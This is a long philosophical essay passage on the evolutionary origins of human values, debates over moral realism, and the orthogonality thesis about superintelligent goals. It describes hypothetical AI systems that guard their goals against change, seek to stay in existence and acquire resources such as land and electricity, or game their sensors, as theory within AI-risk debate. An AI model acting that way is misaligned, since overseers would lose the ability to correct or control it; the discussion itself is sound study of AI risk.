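The experiments measured ratings and brain activity, rather than actual care such as getting up at night to feed a baby. But they show that the features themselves have an effect, because the researchers changed the features while using the same babies.

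The response carries over to animals. Marta Borgi and colleagues found in 2014 that children aged three to six preferred faces with stronger infant features, whether the faces were of babies, dogs or cats. Gary Sherman, Jonathan Haidt and James Coan reported in 2009 that people did better at a game of removing small objects with tweezers after looking at pictures of puppies and kittens than after looking at pictures of adult dogs and cats. They suggested that cuteness prepares people to handle something fragile.

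So selection only needed to build in a response to a few features that, for most of human history, usually belonged to a human baby. A mind with that response will extend it to kittens with very little learning, even without a built-in taste for kittens. Goslings followed Lorenz because of the same sort of rule. Limiting the response to human babies might have required a more complex mechanism, and perhaps made parents slower to respond to their own babies.

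A general learner without the response would have no such reason to be fond of kittens. It might study them while they were still surprising, or keep them because they grow into cats that catch mice, but its interest would presumably end once it had learned enough about them or the mice were gone. The response would also be of little use to a species whose young never needed care. A sea turtle, for example, buries her eggs and leaves, so selection has had little opportunity to favour tenderness towards hatchlings.

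Biologists might call affection for kittens, or a parent's love for an adopted child, a misdirected response. But whether the carer is mistaken by their own standards depends on what they want and believe.

Suppose a woman finds a kitten shivering in a shed and takes it home. She knows it is a cat, and she wants it to be warm and fed. Once it is, she has achieved what she set out to do, and she has no false belief to correct. Now suppose she spends the night comforting a realistic toy that she mistakes for a kitten. The same features trigger the same feelings, but she wanted to relieve a creature's distress and no creature was in distress. She will probably feel foolish when she learns it was a toy.

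People can also make mistakes with real animals. Someone who wants to reduce animal suffering, but gives all their money to a kitten shelter because the kittens in its advertisement had enormous eyes, may be neglecting chickens or rats that suffer more and would cost less to help. By their own standard, an animal's looks shouldn't determine whether they help it. A cat lover who also loves songbirds has a related problem, because a cat that goes outside may kill them.

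It is sometimes hard to say what caring for another species should aim at. A commenter on Soares's essay thought that human altruism extends to animals because it aims at something general, such as keeping another being's options open, rather than relying on the complicated values that humans share. Another commenter replied that the easiest way to give someone more options may be to make them much more intelligent, at the risk of destroying what they currently want. For example, a kitten made intelligent enough to do mathematics would have far more options, but most cat owners would feel that they had lost the kitten.

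People who learn why they find kittens appealing are in much the same position as Soares's AI when it notices that its kindness depends on a smiling face. Some begin to worry about less appealing animals, such as rats, while others decide that their concern for cats was sentimental. Their response may depend on whether they wanted the animal not to suffer or only enjoyed the warm feeling.

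## Are human values special among possible values?

The questioner in the 2012 exchange thought that human values are as contingent as a broad class of other values and no more special. An intelligent descendant of sea turtles, for example, might find kittens no more appealing than gravel. Whether the questioner was right depends on what "special" means and on which other values are compared with human ones.

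### Four ways of being special

A value might be special because evolution would be likely to produce it again if life started over. It might be unusually simple to describe. Minds that began by wanting different things might all come to hold it if they thought for long enough. Or it might be correct whatever anyone thinks of it, just as Jupiter had moons before anyone saw them.

A value can be special in one of these ways without being special in the others. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street lists judgements that people could make but don't, such as that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. That rule is much simpler than anyone's idea of a good friendship, but it is hard to see why selection would favour it or why anyone would adopt it after reflection. The tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own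 group probably helped our ancestors to reproduce and might well evolve again, but many people reject it when they think about it. Agreement doesn't guarantee correctness, because even if every mind hated boredom, that might only be a fact about how minds work.

Human values as a whole are not simple. One could specify the Mickey Mouse goal with a drawing and an instruction to make more like it, but nobody has managed to write down everything people want from friendship. Street says human values look like a "disparate mishmash" of concerns about oneself, one's family, strangers and so on. But she finds that many of the basic ones are alike in linking a situation to a response that would have helped our ancestors reproduce.

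This is close to the defender's idea that human values are fragments of one value, but it doesn't make the fragments simple. The phrase "whatever helped the ancestors to reproduce" is short, but it fits lions and bees as well as it fits people. Nobody could work out human values from it without a great deal of history, just as nobody could work out the numbers from the phrase "the telephone number of everyone in Leeds" without a directory.

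### Compared with what?

Whether something is contingent, meaning that it could easily have been different, depends on which alternatives are considered. That a Norwegian speaks Norwegian is a matter of luck when the comparison is with everyone on Earth, but not when it is with people who grew up in Norway.

The widest comparison is with every possible goal system. Imagine a world that can be in only ten states, and let a goal system be a ranking of those states from best to worst. There are

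$$10! = 3{,}628{,}800$$

such rankings, so somebody who picked one at random would have less than one chance in three million of picking the human one. The same is true of the ranking a Mickey Mouse enthusiast would have, and of every other particular ranking. In this class the questioner is right almost by arithmetic, because no ranking is any more special than the rest.

That result depends on giving every ranking the same weight. If simpler goals count for more, with each extra bit in a goal's description halving its weight, then a 1,000-bit goal has $2^{900}$ times less weight than a 100-bit goal. Human values would then be far less likely than the Mickey Mouse goal. Nobody knows which weighting is right, or whether any real process chooses goals in either way.

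The alternatives are much narrower if we compare humans only with other evolved social species. Street points out that creatures who took danger as a reason to approach, or kinship as a reason to attack, would run off cliffs and kill their young. Such values are possible but would soon disappear. Surviving species still differ a great deal. If people had evolved more like lions, Street suggests, men might often feel that a situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers would not hold it against them for long. If people had evolved more like social insects, they might value their own survival only if it helped the community.

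In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), Charles Darwin separated what such species would share from what they would not. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once it became about as intelligent as people are. Hunger passes quickly and is hard to recall vividly, but the social instinct is always there. So an animal that had abandoned a companion to get food would remember doing so after its hunger had passed, and would feel dissatisfied.

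But Darwin thought that different social animals could have consciences that approve of different things. If people lived exactly as hive bees do, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. If he was right, intelligent social animals are likely to develop some kind of conscience, but whether it resembles the human kind depends on how they live.

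Many values look even less contingent when we compare only human cultures. In a 2019 study, Oliver Scott Curry and colleagues searched ethnographic records from 60 societies for moral judgements about seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, such as helping relatives, returning favours and dividing disputed goods. They found that 961 of 962 judgements were favourable. The records don't show how much weight each society gave to these behaviours when they conflicted, and societies that have traded or fought with one another are not independent cases. Still, it would be very misleading to call the approval of returned favours an accident of one culture.

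Even in this class, some of the four values named in 2012 depend on local history. Nobody valued films in 1800, and nobody in the Americas could be fond of a domestic kitten until Europeans brought cats there. A machine that learned its goals from human writing would also belong partly in this class, so counting all possible goals would be little help in predicting which ones it was likely to have.

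### What evolution tends to repeat

In convergent evolution, separate lineages independently evolve similar traits, as birds, bats and insects did with wings. If a social value has evolved many times, it probably isn't a fluke of human history.

Parental care is the best example of a human value that has evolved repeatedly. Darwin noted parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it", in starfish, spiders and earwigs, though most of the earwigs' relatives lack it. Judith Mank and colleagues concluded in 2005 that care by fathers, by mothers and by both parents had each arisen repeatedly among ray-finned fishes. Care is particularly useful when the young are few and helpless, as they have been in a great many species.

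Play may have evolved several times as well. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported giving a floating pill bottle to eight giant Pacific octopuses. Two of them repeatedly blew jets of water at it, which sent it round the tank and back to them. The last common ancestor of octopuses and people lived more than 500 million years ago and was probably some kind of worm, so it is unlikely that both inherited play from it.

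Reciprocity also appears in species distantly related to humans. Black hamlets are reef fish that produce both eggs and sperm. When two of them mate, one lays a few eggs for the other to fertilise, and then they swap roles, so neither can take much advantage of the other. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry companions, and Gerald Carter and Gerald Wilkinson found in 2013 that the food a bat had received from a companion was a better predictor than kinship of what it gave that companion.

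All of this is behaviour, like the baboons' grooming, and an earwig may guard her eggs without feeling anything like love. So convergence on a behaviour is only weak evidence of convergence on a final value.

A long experiment with bacteria shows how much evolution can depend on accident even when conditions are the same. In 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations of *E. coli* from a common ancestor and kept them in identical flasks. All twelve evolved faster growth and larger cells, but only one evolved the ability to feed on the citrate in its flask, after about 31,500 generations. When Zachary Blount and colleagues restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again only from samples taken after generation 20,000. An earlier mutation had apparently made it possible, and the other populations may never have had that mutation.

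Human values probably include both kinds of trait. Care for the young, play and some form of exchange solve problems that many animals face, so they are probably not unique to the human line. The human mixture of values is much less likely to recur. Chimpanzees and bonobos separated only one or two million years ago, yet chimpanzees carry out lethal raids on their neighbours, while bonobos often mingle peacefully with theirs. An octopus is clever and sometimes playful, but it lives mostly alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. If octopuses had developed science, they might have valued games without understanding the desire for a family.

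### Street's dilemma

Even a value that nearly every species evolved might not be correct. Street's paper is about realists, who think that at least some truths about value hold independently of all our evaluative attitudes, including those we would have after reflection. On such a view Hitler was depraved, and would have been even if everybody had come to admire him. Her argument against realism goes roughly like this:

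1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. Either this influence had nothing to do with the independent truths about value, or there was some relation between them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our judgements about value are probably false, unless we have been amazingly lucky.
4. If there was a relation, selection must have favoured our ancestors partly because they could recognise these truths.
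5. Science offers a better explanation of why people value what they do, and that explanation doesn't mention such truths.

To support the first premise, Street compares common judgements with their opposites. Nearly everyone thinks they have a stronger duty to help their own children than to help strangers, and hardly anyone thinks the reverse. She argues that selection acted on something more basic than whole moral judgements, such as the pull a bird feels towards feeding its chicks, and that people's reflective judgements grew partly out of such pulls. Darwin's bees, for example, would be as sure of their duty to kill their brothers as people are of their duty to protect theirs.

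Street supports the third premise by comparing selection's influence on our values to wind and tides steering a boat bound for Bermuda. The boat might arrive, but only by luck. One could object that people can reflect on their values and correct them. She answers that reflection always tests some values against others, so if selection distorted nearly all of them, it also distorted the ones we use to correct the rest. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, likewise argues that moral reflection isn't autonomous enough to escape evolution's influence.

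The last two premises concern what she calls the tracking account, which says that people judge that they should care for their children because this is true and recognizing it helped their ancestors. Her rival explanation is that ancestors who made this judgement looked after their children and so left more of them. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't need independent truths. It is also clearer about how the judgement helped. An animal that fails to notice a fire may burn to death, so any explanation of why noticing fires is useful has to mention fires, but moral truths don't physically harm people who fail to notice them. Finally, her explanation can account for why people are so ready to mistreat outsiders, which the tracking account can't do by saying that outsiders deserve it.

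Some realists still defend tracking. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that all three main objections to it fail. Others suggest that people grasp moral truths as a by-product of general intelligence, as is presumably the case with astrophysics. Street replies that an ability this specialised could no more be a by-product than the human eye. That seems hasty, since people also do advanced mathematics without having evolved for it. But astronomers can check their theories against observations, and it is much less clear what would correct a species whose moral starting points were all wrong.

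Pain is a harder case for Street, because it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it. She notes that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but say it no longer bothers them. If that sensation still counts as pain, the patient may have no reason to get rid of it. If it doesn't, part of what makes something a pain is that the sufferer dislikes it, so its badness depends on an attitude. A realist could accept this and claim only that pain is bad whatever people *believe* about it. That realism is weaker than the one she attacks, and it would cover only a small part of what people value.

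Street concludes that truths about value depend on the attitudes of those who value things. People can still be wrong on this view. For example, a man who despises foreigners is mistaken if his contempt wouldn't survive comparison with everything else he cares about. But neither he nor Darwin's bees can be mistaken by a standard independent of all their own attitudes.

### Enoch's third factor

The philosopher David Enoch defended realism in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism* (2010). According to the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), Enoch looks for a third factor to connect our moral beliefs with the moral truths. Hot weather is a third factor of this sort for ice-cream sales and sunburn, which go together because it causes both.

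His third factor is survival. Selection pushed our ancestors towards beliefs that helped them survive, such as the belief that they should feed their children. If survival is at least somewhat good, then feeding children is usually good too, and many of these beliefs are true, although the truths didn't cause them. People can then use the true beliefs to correct the rest. The coincidence in Street's third premise now requires only one piece of luck, that selection happens to favour something good.

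An obvious objection is that Enoch assumes a moral truth in order to show that people can know moral truths. Michael Klenk's *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?* (2017) sets out both sides of this. Relying on a moral belief looks circular when the reliability of moral beliefs is in doubt. But it may be impossible to explain why any kind of belief is reliable without assuming that some beliefs of that kind are true. For example, nobody could show that eyesight works without looking at anything. Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, tries to avoid the problem by arguing that realists can answer one half of the dilemma if a certain claim about value is true, and the other half if it is false.

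The comparison with eyesight helps Enoch less than it seems to. People can discover that their eyesight is bad by using it, for instance when they walk into a door they thought was open. But a species that checks its values by asking whether survival is good will nearly always answer yes, because selection would have led it to believe this whether or not it was true. Darwin's bees could use the same argument to defend their own values. They might even agree with people that survival is good, and justify killing their brothers as necessary for the hive to survive.

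In a related objection, Daniel Korman and Dustin Locke (2020) argued that you should give up your beliefs about a subject if you think the facts about it neither explain those beliefs nor are explained by them, even if you could use the beliefs to argue for your own reliability. Suppose a hypnotist tosses a coin and, because it lands heads, makes you believe that the number of stars in the galaxy is even. You could reason that the number is even, that the hypnotist made you think so, and that the hypnotist therefore led you to the truth, but this reasoning shouldn't convince anyone. Koon (2021) also defends arguments like Street's, provided that people should match their confidence to how reliable they have reason to think they are.

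Realists can reply that the claim that survival is good differs from a random claim about stars, because it still seems obvious however long anyone thinks about it. That is true, but it would seem obvious to any evolved creature. Enoch has shown that a realist's beliefs can fit together, but he has given someone who already doubted that human values are correct much less reason to believe it.

### Would reflective minds agree?

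Minds might still agree in the end, whether or not there are independent truths. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses one version of this hope in an essay on C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*. Lewis believed in an objective moral law, which he called the Tao, and thought that cultures throughout history had broadly recognised it. Carlsmith notes that the quotations Lewis collected from different traditions illustrate this claim but don't establish it.

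Changes in moral opinion are better evidence. Slavery was legal in most of the world in 1700, and today almost no government defends it. Henry Sidgwick made a similar point about Darwin's bees when he said that a "superior bee" would want a milder way to control the population than killing its brothers. Darwin doubted this because many human societies had controlled their populations by killing baby girls. The end of slavery also isn't pure evidence of reflection, since navies and civil wars did much to end it.

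The main argument against convergence is that reflection has to start from somewhere. Helping an agent that wants only paperclips see what follows from its values makes it better at making paperclips. Even people with the same starting point can end up in different places. Suppose a man believes that all lives count equally in what he ought to do, that if all lives count equally, he must save two people rather than one, and that he may save his own daughter rather than two strangers. He can't consistently hold all three beliefs, but he can fix this by dropping any one of them, so there are three places he could end up. With ten independent conflicts like this, there would be $3^{10}$, or 59,049, possible outcomes. Some are more likely than others because some beliefs are firmer, but consistency alone doesn't determine which one he reaches.

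Carlsmith doubts that each person has a settled set of values to discover. He imagines a parent who wonders whether to teach a small child to share, and worries that the child might be an admirer of Ayn Rand at heart who would, on reflection, despise such lessons. The child's values are probably still partly unformed, and the parent's choice will help to settle what the child would later endorse. He thinks adults' values are still partly unformed too. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) he argues that people can't always try to approximate the self they would become under ideal conditions, and sometimes have to create themselves.

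Slate Star Codex's *Value Differences As Differently Crystallized Metaphysical Heuristics* explains disagreement in a way that could support either side. It traces many values to rules of thumb from evolution, childhood and culture that people came to value for their own sake. If two people disagree only because they learned different rules for reaching the same end, reflection could bring them together. But if each has come to value their rule apart from its original purpose, they may fully understand where it came from and still disagree.

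Convergence is therefore fairly plausible, at least on some questions, among people whose values already overlap a lot. We have little reason to expect it among all possible minds unless realism is true and those minds can somehow detect the truth. Carlsmith leans against realism but doesn't rule it out, partly because it is also hard to explain how people know about mathematics.

### Loyalty to contingent values

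If people could easily have valued other things, perhaps they should care less about what they do value. A devout Catholic in Kraków may be troubled that she would have been an equally devout Hindu if she had grown up in Varanasi. Her faith includes claims about the world, and her upbringing would have made her confident of them whether or not they were true. Moral realists have the same reason to worry, since they think their values are claims about something independent of themselves.

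Lewis thought the worry was worse for people who reject the Tao. He imagined a generation that understood human nature well enough to decide what later generations would value. They might want to be guided by duty, but they would know that natural causes had produced their sense of duty and that they could now alter those causes. Lewis argued that they couldn't use duty as the standard for judging duty itself.

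Carlsmith replies that it can be both. People who could make themselves love rocks and cruelty might refuse because doing so would lead to a world of rocks and cruelty, which they don't want. They would be judging by the values they have, but they have never had anything else to judge by. Similarly, a mother knows that if she had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child and loved that one. It would be odd if this made her love her son any less.

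How easily a value could have been different is a fact about its causes, as is its evolutionary origin. Such a fact gives someone a reason to care more or less about the value only through something else they value, such as a principle of caring less about anything they could easily not have cared about. If that principle is as contingent as their other values, then by its own standard nobody should care much about it. *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* finds a similar gap in the arguments against moral knowledge. It argues that their central claim has two readings, one of which is plausible but irrelevant to knowledge, while the other would be relevant but is false.

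It isn't clear that independent truths would secure anyone's loyalty either. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, argues that even if such truths exist and people know many of them, knowing what one ought to do doesn't settle what to do. Suppose people and bees each have a word like "ought", the two words pick out different facts, and both species know all these facts. A person who learned that she ought to spare her brother in the human sense, and ought to kill him in the bees' sense, would still have to decide what to do. She would surely spare him, but her love for him would explain that better than her knowledge of the facts.

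Loyalty to one's own values doesn't imply a right to force them on others. If nobody's values are correct independently of everyone's attitudes, people can't justify remaking a stranger's mind by saying that the stranger has missed the truth. Carlsmith points out that this wouldn't be enough justification even if realism were true, just as Christians can think they have the truth without approving of inquisitions. He thinks it would be permissible to stop a Nazi who was about to kill five children by shooting him with a dart that made him kind. It would be quite different to use the dart on a law-abiding neighbour who only wanted to stack boxes of paperclips in her garden, because she isn't about to kill anyone, even though her values are as contingent as the Nazi's.

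## What the argument shows about intelligence and goals

The questioner in 2012 thought that if human values are one set among many, a very capable machine could have a goal that humans find absurd. Philosophers call this idea the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) pictured intelligence and final goals as two axes at right angles, with a possible agent at nearly every point on the graph. A machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a beach could then be as intelligent as one whose goal is to cure diseases.

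Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a very simple system that may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, or a mind that badly wants to be stupid and so won't stay intelligent for long. He also uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight headache next Wednesday. Parfit thought him irrational, and Bostrom can agree, because the man could still be a superb planner. Similarly, even if there are moral truths that move anyone who fully understands them, a machine could plan brilliantly without being able to understand them.

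The narrow definition of "intelligence" is the right one for judging what such a machine might do, even though it makes the thesis easier to defend and so may look like a trick. How much a machine can change the world depends mainly on how well it plans.

### Possible, easy and likely

People often confuse three claims about an intelligent machine with an absurd goal: that it is possible, that it would be as easy to build as any other intelligent machine, and that somebody is likely to build it. The first can be true even if the other two are false. For example, a cathedral made of cheese is possible, but it would be much harder to build than a stone one, and nobody is likely to build it.

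Let $I$ stand for high intelligence and $g$ for some final goal. The claim about possibility says only that at least one design has both. One way to put the claim about ease is

$$C(I, g) \approx C(I) + C(g)$$

where $C$ is the difficulty of building something. If this is right, engineers who can build the intelligence and can specify the goal will find it no harder to combine them than to combine any other pair. The claim about likelihood concerns $P(g \mid I)$, the chance that a highly intelligent machine has the goal $g$, given how people will actually go about building such machines.

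Bostrom argues mainly that a superintelligence could in principle have almost any goal. In a footnote, he denies that it would be easy in practice to give it whatever goal one liked, even for somebody who knew how to build it. But he also thinks a machine whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human-like values. Goertzel complained that Bostrom gives no evidence for this.

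A reader of Muehlhauser and Goertzel's dialogue described a more specific problem. A machine gets information about the world only through its sensors, and no sensor measures the number of paperclips in the universe. A machine that tried to maximise the paperclips its camera showed might put one in a box lined with mirrors instead of making more. Calculating pi avoids this problem because the machine can check the digits internally, but for the Mickey Mouse goal it would have to distinguish a universe full of images from a picture held up to its camera. Bostrom is probably right about pi, but a goal that is easy to describe to a person can still be hard to build into a machine.

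### Armstrong's three steps

In *General purpose intelligence* (2012), the researcher Stuart Armstrong gives a longer defence, aimed at philosophers who assume that a clever enough machine would work out the right morality. He leaves out goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that an agent would need, say, five years to check each one. He then argues in three steps, from agents that could exist in theory to superintelligent ones that people could build.

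The first step relies partly on AIXI, a mathematical agent with unlimited computing power described by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. Armstrong claimed that AIXI would work with any utility function, but accepted a reader's correction that it maximises a reward that arrives through its senses and is hard to redirect towards goals about the world. His other argument doesn't depend on AIXI. Anyone who thinks that no efficient agent could have a particular goal must also think that a whole society devoted to building such an agent would fail after a million years of trying, and that no kind of training or evolution could produce one. Both claims are very hard to believe when the goal is about Mickey Mouse.

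The second step concerns machines about as capable as a person. Saints, serial killers and conceptual artists already have very different goals, and a digital copy of any of them would presumably share the original's goals. Armstrong extends the range by pointing out that many people would work hard and ingeniously towards almost anything if someone held a gun to their heads. He imagines a machine that combines the hostage and the gunman. One part is clever and has survival as its main goal. The other part can be fairly stupid, as long as it can measure progress towards a goal such as making paperclips and will erase the clever part if progress is too slow. The machine as a whole then works towards making paperclips.

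Before turning to superintelligence in the third step, Armstrong separates two ways the thesis could fail. There might be some goals that no human-designed superintelligence could have, which he calls incompleteness. Or all such superintelligences might end up with one of a few goals, which he calls convergence. People who expect a clever machine to be kind are relying on something like convergence, which would have to happen even if designers wanted another goal and did their best to prevent it.

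Armstrong also imagines an "Oracle", a superintelligence that only answers questions accurately. A much less capable machine could use it to predict the result of each available action, then choose the action that would produce the most paperclips. In the notation used earlier, the Oracle supplies the predictions $f$ and the other machine supplies the score $u$. If convergence were true, either nobody could build an Oracle or it would stop working when someone connected it to the wrong machine. Armstrong also repeats an online commentator's joke, which asks how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

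This makes possibility very plausible and convergence unlikely, though Armstrong admits that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness. One reader suggested that convergence might still happen if a machine can't improve itself beyond a certain point without philosophical ability, and if that ability makes every mind that has it choose the same goal. For example, philosophers dislike arbitrariness, and a perfect philosopher might conclude that every goal except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain is arbitrary. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should have this effect when nobody would expect it of mathematical ability.

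Another reader gave a better answer, that an agent with a definite goal has no reason to switch to a less arbitrary one. If it wants paperclips, replacing that goal with pleasure will get it fewer paperclips. The first reader replied that people don't have definite goals in this sense and may need philosophy to arrive at any. If the first superintelligences are like people in this respect, their goals could change a great deal as they think, though not necessarily in the same direction.

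### What modules can and cannot rule out

Armstrong's hostage and gunman are modules with different goals, but together they make a machine with one overriding goal. Similarly, the employees of a toy company have many different values, but the company may make only Mickey Mouse figurines. So even if every general intelligence had to consist of modules, the defender's argument wouldn't show that a mind devoted to Mickey Mouse is impossible.

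The modular argument could still affect how easy or likely such a mind is. If the only practical way to build a general intelligence is to combine many learning systems, each with its own reward, engineers would need to do extra work to make them all serve one goal, as Armstrong needs a gunman. Most machines would then probably have several values. Humans evolved many values for reasons that might also apply to a machine with limited knowledge and time. But if engineers can train one large system on one reward, we can infer little about the result from how evolution produced human values.

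Having many values also doesn't make a mind humane. A machine could have twenty final values, including large crystals, prime numbers, silence and a particular shade of blue. Its values would be varied enough to satisfy the defender, but it might have no interest in people. Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that agents with widely different final goals have reason to stay in existence, keep their goals, become more capable and acquire resources. The machine would therefore have a use for much of what people need, such as land and electricity, in pursuing all twenty values.

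### Goertzel's case

In his dialogue with Muehlhauser, Goertzel accepted that the orthogonality thesis might be true "in principle", but questioned whether that mattered. He wanted to know which combinations of intelligence and goals were likely in practice. In the second part of the dialogue, he proposed an Interdependency Thesis, the view that intelligence and final goals are "highly and subtly interdependent" in the actual world.

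One objection was that working out how every action serves an explicit goal takes a lot of computation, so a real intelligence would probably rely partly on processes that it doesn't consciously direct. These processes interact with the world and could lead the system away from its official goal. Muehlhauser answered that intelligent systems are intelligent precisely because they construct plans for achieving their final goals, instead of following fixed rules.

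Both can be partly right, because habits can serve a goal that an agent checks only now and then. Suppose that weighing a decision against the goal takes 100 units of computation and following a habit takes 1. An agent that weighed all of its next 100 decisions would use 10,000 units. If it weighed one and left the rest to habit, it would use 199, about twice what it would use if it never considered the goal. So the computation needed to weigh decisions is a good reason to use habits, but a weak reason to expect the goal to disappear. Bostrom says that an agent may drop part of its goal if storing or processing that part takes more resources than it is worth. But this would make its goals simpler, which is little reason to expect it to value what humans value rather than pictures of Mickey Mouse.

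Goertzel's second reason was that an intelligence free to revise its goals through experience would drift away from stupid ones. Muehlhauser asked whether it would ever choose to change its goals. An agent that wants Mickey Mouse images now can predict that it will make fewer of them if its goal changes, so it has a reason to protect that goal.

Bostrom lists exceptions to this. An agent might adopt honesty as a final goal, and let others verify that it has, because nobody would trade with it otherwise. It might also already want to become more compassionate. People who decide to have a child often know they will come to love the child for its own sake, even if they don't particularly like children yet. In all of these cases, though, something the agent already wants gives it a reason to change. An agent devoted to Mickey Mouse might become honest to win trading partners, but it has no such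 reason to become bored with Mickey Mouse.

A system's goals can also drift without the system deciding to change them, especially if it isn't yet capable enough to protect them. This is the more plausible version of Goertzel's argument. However, Armstrong asks why drift should lead to a few sensible goals instead of a wider range of goals than the designers intended. Goertzel didn't describe a process that would remove the stupid goals.

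He was more definite about pi. He thought a superintelligence would be unlikely to keep calculating its digits as a goal, because that is a simple operation that doesn't require superintelligence. A reader answered that some people happily devote their working lives to pi, inventing faster methods, proving theorems and building special computers. Bostrom gives a further reason why even a modest goal can occupy a very intelligent machine. A machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep checking the number, because each check would make it slightly more certain that the number was right. It would never have a reason to stop if it had no better use for its resources.

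Goertzel objected to instrumental convergence too. Bostrom's argument covers a "wide range" of goals, which need not include nearly all the goals that machines could really have. Goertzel thought that inferring what machines will probably do from what would be useful to them assumed a process like natural selection. Muehlhauser replied that planning is enough, since any agent that looks for good plans will notice that more resources help. That seems right for an agent with large and long-term goals. But Goertzel also doubted that "optimising" would be a useful description of a superhuman mind, and compared the term to a dog's description of a human as an "eating and mating power". The dog's description would leave out most of what matters in human life, but its prediction that people will eat would usually be correct.

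### Nobody is building a random mind

Goertzel's most often repeated argument is about random minds. In a 2010 essay carried by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), he tried to reconstruct why people at the Singularity Institute expected advanced AI to be so dangerous. As he understood it, part of their reasoning was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not be friendly to humans. In the first part of his dialogue with Muehlhauser, he recalled hearing this from Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute in a guest lecture to a class he was teaching. He answered that nobody was proposing to build a random mind. He wanted to give a machine goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like design, then raise it carefully as part of society.

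This is correct as an objection to counting all possible goals, since what matters is the range of goals that builders are likely to produce. Armstrong agrees with much of it. He expects the thesis to narrow as researchers learn how the first such machines will work. He thinks that by the time one is nearly finished, the likely outcomes will be the goals its designers wanted and a few specific ways of getting them wrong. Until then, he says, people should assume that a future superintelligence could have almost any goals, because they know so little about it.

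The dispute is about how accurately builders can give a machine the goals they intend. Bostrom names three ways to predict what a superintelligence will want. Its designers may succeed in giving it a particular goal, it may inherit its motives from a copied human brain, or one can work out what would be useful to it whatever it wants. Goertzel's plan depends on the first way and perhaps on something like the second. But builders who try to make a machine kind could fail even though the mind they produce isn't random.

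By 2025 this was the main point of dispute over Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which its critics Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) called the closest thing to a canonical case for doom. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* notes that the claim in the book's title is limited to superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques". Yudkowsky and Soares think these techniques grow a system through training without letting anyone choose its goals.

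*Why "Everyone Dies" Gets AGI All Wrong*, Goertzel's reply from October 2025, makes much the same arguments as he did in 2012. He repeated the point about random minds, described future machines as humanity's "mind children", and suggested that thousands or millions of people should take part in building and governing them. A reader pointed out that the book doesn't call beneficial AGI impossible, since it is about systems grown with current methods. Goertzel is trying to build a different kind of system because he thinks language models lack the right design. His view of how much the method of construction matters is closer to the book's than the tone of either suggests.

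He also gave new examples of interdependence. Mammals are generally more intelligent than reptiles or earthworms and tend to be more affectionate, and humans extend their compassion further than most mammals do. The pattern is real, but intelligence may not be its cause. Because mammals feed their young, selection tends to favour tenderness, and the young have time to learn before they have to fend for themselves. A machine without parents or offspring could be intelligent without being tender.

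Even if intelligence makes kind goals more likely, the effect might not be large enough to make them common. If 1 per cent of simple machines and 10 per cent of brilliant ones had kind goals, intelligence and goals would be interdependent, as Goertzel says, but 90 per cent of brilliant machines would still have other goals. In a later debate with the interviewer Liron Shapira, Goertzel said that a superintelligence might well converge on compassion even if it started out "kind of nasty", but that he hadn't quite managed to convince himself of it. In *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira took this as partial agreement with the orthogonality thesis. Goertzel denied it and called the thesis "very dishonest and misleading". His complaint is fair if somebody uses possibility as evidence of likelihood, but his own doubt about convergence is enough to support the thesis.

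### An angle between the axes

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks the picture of two axes is mistaken. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), she rejects the view that all minds would come to share one set of values as they became more intelligent, mainly because a paperclip maximiser seems coherent. But she also rejects a strong form of orthogonality, which she attributes to Yudkowsky, in which giving an intelligent agent a particular goal adds no difficulty beyond computing how to achieve it. She takes this to imply that a program for an intelligent agent with a goal should be about as long as a program for the intelligence plus a description of the goal.

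Taylor thinks that minds don't divide neatly into intelligence and goals. An animal needs a certain kind of brain to live socially, so a much simpler animal is unlikely to have the values of a social one. An animal that can't do mathematics can't value an elegant proof as mathematicians do. When a reader objected that people often have goals they can't achieve, Taylor replied that she was thinking about whether an agent could have a particular value at all.

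Learning can also disturb values that an agent already has. Taylor compares this to discovering that a house has more rooms than one thought, connected differently, so that the old floor plan has to be warped to fit the new one. Suppose that twins promise always to open their birthday presents at the same moment, and then leave on different spaceships. If they learn the theory of relativity, they will find that two distant events can be simultaneous for one twin and not for the other. They have to decide what to care about instead, perhaps the time on their own clocks or a signal from Earth, and they can't learn from physics which of these is closest to what they wanted.

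This is a good objection to the claim about ease, and to the idea that a goal could stay exactly the same through any amount of learning. It is less reassuring than Goertzel's thesis, because Taylor doesn't expect the warping to lead towards human values. She thinks that aligning a superintelligence with people's current values is probably impossible, and prefers to think about modest increases in intelligence. She also suspects that the relationship is close to full convergence, while one of her readers guessed that the angle was nearer 60 degrees than 3. Neither can measure the angle, so we can learn little from these numbers except that the two disagree.

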